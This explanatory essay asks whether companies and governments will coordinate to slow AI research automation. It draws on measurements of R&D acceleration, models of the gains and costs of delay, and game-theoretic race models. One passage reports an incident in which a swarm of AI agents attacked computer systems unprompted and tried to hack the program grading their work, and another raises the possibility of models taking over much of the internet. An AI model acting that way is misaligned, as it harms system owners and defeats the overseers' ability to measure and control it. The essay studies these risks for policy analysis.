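# Will humanity coordinate to slow the automation of science by AI?

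## What is the automation of science, and what would it mean to slow it?

The automation of science means that AI systems take over the steps of research: choosing questions, designing and running experiments, proving results and interpreting them. Computers have done scientists' arithmetic since the 1940s, but until recently people did nearly all of the rest. AI systems now do a growing share of it, including some of the research that produces better AI. The use of AI to improve AI has led even some of the companies involved to discuss slowing down. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, argues that the world should be able to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Whether companies and governments will do so depends in part on what is speeding up, and by how much.

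In August 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. He meant AI that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. PASTA could be a collection of specialised systems, with some writing papers, others checking them for errors and others assigning the work. It also would not have to match people at everything, which is what "artificial general intelligence" usually means.

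Karnofsky expected PASTA to set off an explosion of discovery through a feedback loop. New ideas come from minds, and the number of human minds grows slowly. But many copies of an AI researcher can run at once, and some can work on making more and better AI researchers, which then have more ideas. He argued that the computers of 2021 did not start this loop because they could not do all the necessary steps, so people remained the bottleneck.

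This loop separates AI research from the other sciences. If an AI system proves a theorem or discovers an enzyme that cuts DNA in a new way, the system itself gets no better. But if it finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI), its makers can use the compute they save to build a stronger model and set that model to work on the next improvement. This part of the automation of science is called AI research automation. Its end point is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own, more capable successors; it is "full" when humans are no longer needed. Most calls for restraint concern AI research, because their supporters fear that the loop could move too fast for people to follow and correct.

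AI research and other scientific work are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic expects that a system able to automate AI research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science, so slowing AI research would also delay better tools for medicine. But other sciences are also limited by how long their experiments take. No system, however intelligent, can find out in a week what a drug does to people who take it for decades. An AI experiment is a computer program, and its result often arrives within hours or days.

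### How far AI research automation has gone

Much of the public evidence comes from inside one frontier company. "Frontier" refers to both the most capable current models and the few companies that build them. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, reading the results, choosing what to try next).

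AI has quickly taken over much of the engineering work at Anthropic. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark concede that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines and not their quality. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent guessed that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and the company suspects that this was also somewhat high.

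On research tasks with a fixed goal, the gains look even larger. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and real training runs did not become 52 times faster, so the results are mainly useful for comparing the models with each other and with a human on the same exercise.

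Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic's staff picked out 129 moments in real work sessions from early 2026 when a researcher started on what proved to be a detour. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 beat the human 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But the human had chosen badly at all of these moments. At 127 other moments, when the human's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore decent evidence that models are improving, but it does little to show that they have better judgement than the researchers they work with.

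Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents run a project on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

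All of this is a company's account of its own product, and no outside check came until November. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

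Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a wide range around "twice". For its public estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, or almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life".

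Readers can inspect the benchmark index but must take the main grounds for the 80% on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment for the work, which makes its judgment easier to trust. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

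The 80% is also the figure most open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers speed up has every reason to buy them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute that goes into training the finished model. Tadepalli borrows a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

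Under this formula, doubling both inputs doubles progress. If R&D compute stays constant, labour has to rise about 3.5-fold to double progress. Once Tadepalli allows for the extra compute that Anthropic had reason to add, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

Others, including Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, think that a doubling understates what is happening. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. She argues that researchers' labour is only one ingredient of progress, so AI must multiply that labour by much more than two to double progress. She estimates that software improvements must be arriving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because the easy improvements are made first,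 she settles on roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra and Tadepalli use similar models, and much of the difference between their estimates comes from how fast they think Anthropic's stock of experiment compute grew.

Neither calculation shows whether AI can take over the part of research that people still do. Researchers call that part "taste", which means knowing which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two. In each run, a model was given one of eight AI research problems and designed experiments one after another. The same separate coding agent carried out the experiments in every run, so the model's programming skill did not affect the result. Each run was limited to 40 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip made by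 Nvidia. The study also had 24 human experts, at least two per problem, work under the same limits without AI help in designing experiments, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, was 2.3 times as efficient as that mark, so it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Models' speed at reaching expert results has therefore been improving much faster than their ability to surpass those results. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, where one would expect AI to do best.

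They also chose the problems themselves. Models are still worse than human researchers at choosing between research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was more promising and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing.

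### Why the slowest steps set the pace

We can use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to calculate how much it matters if a few steps stay in human hands. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on coding and experiments and 20 on people deciding what to do and checking the results. If AI does the coding and experiments ten times faster, they take 8 days and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did them instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so no improvement in AI at this work could make the project more than five times faster.

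As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review of that code became the bottleneck, and the company now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change as well. Karnofsky anticipated this difficulty in *Weak point in “most important century”*, where he said the weakest part of his own case was the possibility that AI might automate only 99% of what science needs.

By the same arithmetic, the speedup is capped at 5 times when 80% of the work is automated, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. Automating one more small task late in the process can therefore speed a company up more than all the earlier ones did. A modest acceleration today could be followed by a very large one, or by a long plateau if the remaining steps are hard to automate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration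 over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, among other things.

Some researchers doubt that self-improvement is near. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that AI writing more code shows the technology is helpful but is not "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote of a "hype train". The critics had reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before its essay appeared. But they were speaking in June, and METR's estimate concerns the models themselves rather than the volume of code, which answers part of Giansiracusa's objection.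 Forecasters have also guessed too low lately. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A better reason for doubt is that AI may lack judgement, and Anthropic admits that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce it. Favaro and Clark reply that AI seldom advances through brilliant new ideas. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. They accept that progress could flatten, or that chips and electricity could run short, but think this unlikely because no ability they measure has yet levelled off. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because growth that will later flatten can look much like exponential growth beforehand.

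### What a slowdown could limit

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI research, unlike a plateau of that kind, which the companies would not choose. The mildest form is pacing, in which development continues under limits or waiting periods. One kind of pacing is a speed limit, a rule that restricts how soon or how fast a new model may be used to build the next one. For example, a company that finished a model in March might have to test it until June before its engineers could use it to build a successor. A pause goes further and temporarily stops work on building more capable models, with conditions for restarting. Anthropic observes that a credible pause requires settling in advance what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. A halt is a stop with no date or condition for restarting. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the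 frontier did so too, and if each could check on the rest.

Any of these needs something to act on, and compute is the most tangible candidate. Chips are physical objects, so a government could cap how many a company has or how many it uses for experiments. Tadepalli argues that the evidence from Anthropic favours capping the chips used for experiments, because R&D compute explains so much of the acceleration. But the same chips can serve customers one day and run experiments the next.

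A rule could instead cap the size of training runs, the long computations that produce a model. This would limit the largest models. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration, so a cap might do little about it. Researchers who find ways to train with less compute would also get more out of every run below the cap.

Limits on research activities would address the concern more directly. For example, a rule might forbid AI agents from designing new training methods unless a person approves each experiment. Such a rule would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary software maintenance, but some work at AI companies is both. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and it found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours. This would normally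 count as maintenance, but it also helped Anthropic develop its next model faster.

The remaining option is to restrict the use of one model to build the next. This acts directly on the feedback loop and would still let companies use the same model for mathematics or medicine. It also requires outsiders to know what a company does with its own models on its own machines. METR had eleven weeks' access and the company's consent, but could publish only part of what it learned about this. Amdahl's law suggests a simple version of the rule, in which people must keep doing some step of the work at human speed. In the 100-day project above, keeping the 20 days of human decisions and checking would limit the total speedup to a factor of five, however capable the next model was.

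## What would a slowdown gain, and what would it cost?

A company or government is likely to hold back only if it thinks the extra time is worth more than what it gives up. Supporters of a slowdown want time to make AI systems safe before they become too capable to control. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in some realistic scenarios AI kills or disempowers everyone unless people restrain its development to allow more time for alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend). Sceptics ask what researchers would do with that time, and who would die of curable diseases or fall behind a rival in the meantime.

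### What the time would be for

Calls for a pause go back to at least 2023. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world on their own and were capable of little deception, cheating or hacking. He compares using them to study the dangers of advanced AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

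The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei's main example is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He thinks a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if it gave researchers even an extra year or two before models become that capable, and they spent it on alignment. Capable models can also do some of the alignment research, as in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models.

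Safeguards and laws also take time to develop. Developers have to build and test safeguards against people who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and outside evaluators have to check them. Legislatures take even longer. If the best models' efficiency at AI experiments kept doubling every three months, a law that took a year to pass would apply to models about 16 times as efficient as those its drafters had in mind.

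Amodei gives no calculation to support "a year or two". His proposed slowdown would also harm Anthropic relatively little, since he wants frontier companies to slow down together and keep both their commercial positions and America's lead. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, thinks a year or two would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the safety research, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible.

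### How delay changes the danger

How much a year is worth depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and on how dangerous it is to wait. Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts both into one formula. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the "hazard" of a catastrophe, meaning the chance that it happens this month if it has not happened already:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × (speed at which *F* rises)] × *e*^(−*S*)

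*F* is the capability of the best model, from 0, when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The first term, *h*(*F*), is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of that capability in use. It builds up every month, even if nobody is training a better one. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and *k*(*F*) is that danger per unit of added capability. A chemical plant has both kinds of danger, because accidents can happen during normal operation and when engineers switch to an untried process.

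*S*, the stock of safety knowledge, reduces both kinds of hazard and continues to do so for every later model. During a pause, *F* stops rising, so the step hazard disappears. The state hazard remains but falls as *S* grows.

In this model, a slowdown reduces the step hazard only because researchers learn more before they take the step. If they learn nothing extra and capability rises half as fast, the step hazard is half as large each month but lasts twice as many months, so the total is the same.

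In Gan's example, safety research adds 0.086 to *S* each month, or about 1.03 in a year. Since *e*^(−1.03) is about 0.36, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. If *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed, so *H* is about 1.39. Multiplying by 0.36 lowers *H* to about 0.49 and the chance of catastrophe to 39%. The table applies the same rate to longer delays and to Gan's lower starting chance of 25%. It leaves out the danger during the delay itself.

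| Extra years of safety research | Later hazard multiplied by | Chance of catastrophe, starting from 75% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 39% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

These inputs are assumptions, and Gan describes them as a scenario rather than estimates. Gan took from the AI Futures Project the judgement that stricter safety rules could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, and then chose a rate of learning, 0.36, that would make a 12-month pause have the same effect. Because that rate was not measured from safety research, the example can't show whether a year of research would help that much.

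The calculations do help show where Amodei and Lifland disagree. Someone who starts from a 75% risk and wants it below 1% needs almost five years even at this fast rate, which is roughly Lifland's position. Someone who starts from 25% gets most of the benefit in two years. They may also disagree about the rate. Gan allows the rate to depend on how capable the models are but keeps it constant in the calculations, which leaves out Amodei's main argument, that researchers learn more from better models. A constant rate also doesn't account for researchers probably solving the easiest problems first, so the five-year row is probably too optimistic.

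A pause carries its own risk if people keep using existing models. Suppose the best model has a state hazard of 1% a month and stays in use through a year-long pause. If safety knowledge grows at Gan's rate, that year adds about 0.075 to *H*. The pause also removes 64% of the hazard that would have come later, so it lowers the total only if that later hazard would have been more than about 0.12, an 11% chance of catastrophe. Someone who put the later risk at 3% should not want this pause, even if they cared only about avoiding catastrophe.

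### The price in growth and lives

A slowdown could delay benefits that most people care about. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Economists have tried to work out how much risk such benefits could justify.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer for each year they use it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption. A 1% chance of losing that is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the AI is worth using. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and extra money becomes worth less, so they should stop using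 the AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (economists call this log utility), people should use the AI for the equivalent of 40 years. They would have a one-in-three chance of going extinct and would otherwise end up 55 times richer. If the value of extra money falls somewhat faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI carries a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, they should not use it at all under either assumption.

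In the model, the case against a slowdown depends more on longer lives than on higher incomes. In a second version, people face a one-off risk of extinction in exchange for permanently faster growth. With the more cautious attitude to money, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for faster growth alone. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose their value in the way that extra income does.

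Jones calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up", and he told Stanford GSB Insights that none of his results are predictions or recommendations (*At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, 2024). The models also treat the risk as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to treating AI development as a roll of the dice, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Jones accepts that it might be best to delay until the risk is lower, but he does not work out how long the delay should be.

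In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. His 2014 book on superintelligence did much to start the debate about its dangers. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, if the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching gives people more expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

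That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The limit is also no longer an argument for haste once waiting is possible, since a patient who should eventually have an operation may still be right to wait for a better surgeon.

If launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk and safety work halves that risk every year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best wait at 2.6 years. By then the risk is about 3.4%. Waiting another year would lower it by less than two percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes. If safety work reduces the risk by only 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months, and at 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. Slow progress on safety can therefore be a reason to hurry, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

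The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. If 40 years of remaining life are spread evenly, one person in 40 dies each year. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population, because most people alive today are not close to death. With that lower death rate, the same formula gives a best wait of a little over four years instead of 2.6.

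Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. Extinction is a far greater loss if future generations count too, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

Bostrom partly agrees with Amodei about when to wait. He expects safety research to move fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. He concludes that developers should hurry until that point and pause briefly afterwards. In one scenario, the system is five years away, safety improves slowly until it arrives, and the initial risk is 20%. People should skip the five years if they could, then wait 1.3 years before launching. Amodei thinks the time to slow down has come because today's models are already good enough to learn from. Much of the disagreement is about how closely today's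 models resemble the dangerous ones.

These calculations give different people different reasons to cooperate. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so by Bostrom's reasoning they should want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable do. Jones likewise finds that people on low incomes should be more willing to accept the risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger risks than would be good for humanity. Beliefs about the risk can outweigh these reasons. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, 58, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and he calls Bostrom's case for speed "abhorrent".

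### How much of the benefit would really be late?

Bostrom and Jones both assume that powerful AI would deliver its benefits quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable the models are. AI may well find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years.

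Whether this makes a slowdown less harmful depends on the kind of bottleneck. If every trial takes eight years, a drug that AI discovers a year later will still reach patients a year later. But if hospitals can run only a limited number of trials and there is already a backlog of promising drugs, a year's delay in finding more does patients little harm. Kapoor and colleagues want people to work on improving trials, by studying what prevents drugs from being tested in computer simulations or how regulators could change their procedures. This work doesn't require a more capable model, so it could go ahead during a slowdown.

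However, they are wary of making a slowdown the main defence. They agree it can buy valuable time, but say some people then treat the status quo as the goal, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever happens, so they put more weight on making society resilient to misuse and accidents. Their argument about bottlenecks applies less to those dangers than to the benefits, because a new drug needs a regulator's approval before it can help anyone, while a swarm of agents can break into computers without approval.

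### If others do not slow down

A slowdown may also let whoever is least careful take the lead. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from adopting the leader's ideas, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. In this scenario the follower also gains safety knowledge only half as fast. If the leader waits longer than a year, a less careful rival will therefore have caught up.

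Some rules can lower the chance that the country adopting them causes a catastrophe but raise the chance that some country does. Gan finds this for two rules, a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before companies may use new models for research, when the leader adopts them and the follower keeps racing. Both slow the leader mostly near the end of the race, when models are most dangerous, and this is when the follower can catch up.

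Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while nobody trains new models, so progress jumps when the pause ends and society has no time to adjust. Gan's formula does not capture this last danger, because it measures how far capability rises, not how suddenly. A pause could come too early, achieve nothing visible and leave people unwilling to try again. It might also never end, and then the cures would never come.

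Bostrom thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which a developer with a clear lead uses some of that lead for extra precautions, since this needs no treaty or new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leading developers are at most a few months apart, far less than the 2.6 years in his example, so a wait that long would need the competitors to stop too. In Gan's model, both countries gain when both stop, because each faces less danger and neither falls behind, but each would gain even more by secretly continuing.

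## Why do companies and countries keep racing when many say they would rather slow down?

Many people in the AI industry see themselves in the same position as Gan's two countries. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international way of slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories acknowledged no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's AI lab and xAI all backed a slowdown in September, Connor Martin, a national security specialist, gave the same explanation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

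In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would rather slow down together than race. If AI developers are in one, a promise to slow down is unlikely to hold unless someone enforces it. Whether they are in one depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

### A worked example

Suppose two companies or countries compete for a prize worth 100. If both race, each expects half of it and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. If both slow down, each still expects half and the chance falls to 10%. If one races alone, it expects 90, the other expects 10, and the chance is 25%. In a catastrophe, neither side gets the prize and each loses an amount *D*.

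A side that races alone has a 75% chance of getting its 90 and a 25% chance of losing *D*, so its average payoff is 67.5 − 0.25*D*. The table shows the same calculation for every combination, with three values of *D*.

| This side | The other side | Value to this side | *D* = 100 | *D* = 300 | *D* = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 45 − 0.1*D* | 35 | 15 | −15 |
| Races | Slows | 67.5 − 0.25*D* | 42.5 | −7.5 | −82.5 |
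| Slows | Races | 7.5 − 0.25*D* | −17.5 | −67.5 | −142.5 |
| Races | Races | 35 − 0.3*D* | 5 | −55 | −145 |

A side does better by racing only when *D* is below 150 if its rival slows, and only when *D* is below 550 if its rival races. Below 150, racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With *D* at 100, both sides race and get 5 each, though they would get 35 each if both slowed.

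Between 150 and 550, it is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to slow down if and only if it expects the other to. Above 550, slowing down is best for each side whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement.

In the middle range, slowing down can be a side's better choice even if it isn't sure its rival will slow too. With *D* at 300, a side that slows gains 22.5 if its rival also slows and loses 12.5 if the rival races, so slowing is better if the chance that the rival will slow is above about 36%. The worse both sides think a catastrophe would be, the lower this threshold is. It falls from 70% with *D* at 200 to about 5% with *D* at 500.

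The two sides do need to agree about the risk. Suppose both would lose 300 in a catastrophe, but one thinks every chance of catastrophe in the example is half as large. By its own estimates, this sceptic gets 41.25 by racing if its rival slows, compared with 32.5 by slowing too. It also does better by racing if its rival races, so it races either way. The worried side expects this and races as well, because it gets −55 if both race and −67.5 if it alone slows.

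Both sides think this result is bad. Even the sceptic values a race at −2.5 and a joint slowdown at 32.5. They want the same things and would suffer equally from a catastrophe, but disagreeing about probabilities is enough to stop them cooperating. If both were worried, reassuring each other would be enough. But the sceptic would break an agreement whenever it could get away with it, so any agreement between them needs enforcement.

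*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, finds that two countries face a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from being first is larger than the shared cost of hurrying, and that stable cooperation is possible when the gain is smaller. The study assumes that both countries see the risk in the same way, and concludes that they have to agree on the risk before they can cooperate.

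*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the thresholds at which states' incentives to race change, and assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states that each think losing the race is worth nothing, the formulas give a prisoner's dilemma, or something close to it, when the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of winning. At 8.9 times, slowing down becomes each state's best choice whatever its rival does. These thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2 if the outcome of the race is harder to predict, because cutting corners then gives less advantage. In the paper's worked example, they are 1.5 and 5.5.

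*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, simplifies further by assuming that nothing happens, good or bad, if both sides pause. The game then changes when the chance that a new superintelligence causes doom passes

(value of winning) / (value of winning + cost of doom)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause is better than winning once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly given figures of 10% or more, so if they mean what they say and think human extinction is at least that bad, they should prefer the pause. This is a reasonable inference about those two, but the post leaves out everything they would lose during a pause. The problem of the sceptic also returns if even one rival puts the chance at 1%.

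### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

A two-player game leaves out the effects of having many competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams, each of which has a random level of ability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as ability minus precaution, wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to that team's level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster.

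The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when teams' ability ranges from 0 to 2, so ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. In these calculations, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 67% |
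| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger because each team has less reason to be careful. Dropping some precautions improves a team's chance of winning, but the lower safety matters only if that team wins. With two equal teams that happens half the time, and with five it happens one time in five.

Knowledge of rivals' abilities adds danger when the leader learns that another team is close behind. In the version of the model where everyone's ability is public, the leader takes precautions equal to its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. Less hostility between teams reduces the danger. If each team thinks a rival's success is only half as bad as a disaster, the 42% in the table falls to 23%.

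But adding teams can make the race safer if ability matters enough and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with many teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption and partly reverse the finding about knowledge. They give a state with score *k*₁ a chance of beating a state with score *k*₂ of

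*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If *m* is 2, a lead of 0.5 wins 73% of the time. If *m* is 20, it wins almost always. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is usually larger, so a race in which states know each other's abilities is safer than one in which each knows only its own, unless small leads nearly decide the outcome.

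Ignorance of a rival's progress made the race to build the atomic bomb worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that American scientists hurried partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing towards the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

It is hard to tell which case fits AI. If automating AI research lets the leader pull away, even a lead of a few months could be decisive. AI would then be the exception, where it is dangerous for rivals to know how close they are. But a company can show that it is keeping an agreement without showing how good its AI systems are. Cooperation in the assurance game requires rivals to know that the agreement is being kept, while the danger in these game-theoretic models comes from rivals knowing each other's capabilities.

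Rivals who face each other repeatedly can often cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish cheating in the next round. Abraham and colleagues model this with two countries that choose between steady and accelerated development in every round. The game ends when artificial general intelligence arrives, which may happen in any round. Until then, both countries earn money from the AI they already have. The threat of retaliation can keep both at the steady pace if arrival is unlikely in any given round and they earn more when both go steadily than when both accelerate.

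If AGI could arrive in the next round, there may be no later round in which to retaliate. Cooperation that depends on the threat of retaliation therefore gets weaker as AI research speeds up, which is when most supporters of a slowdown want it. But the danger may also look larger by then, which would strengthen the case for cooperating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding risks that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

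### Does racing to superintelligence defeat its own purpose?

The usual argument for an American race is that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States must build it before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts that superintelligence would give this advantage, but argues that this makes racing self-defeating.

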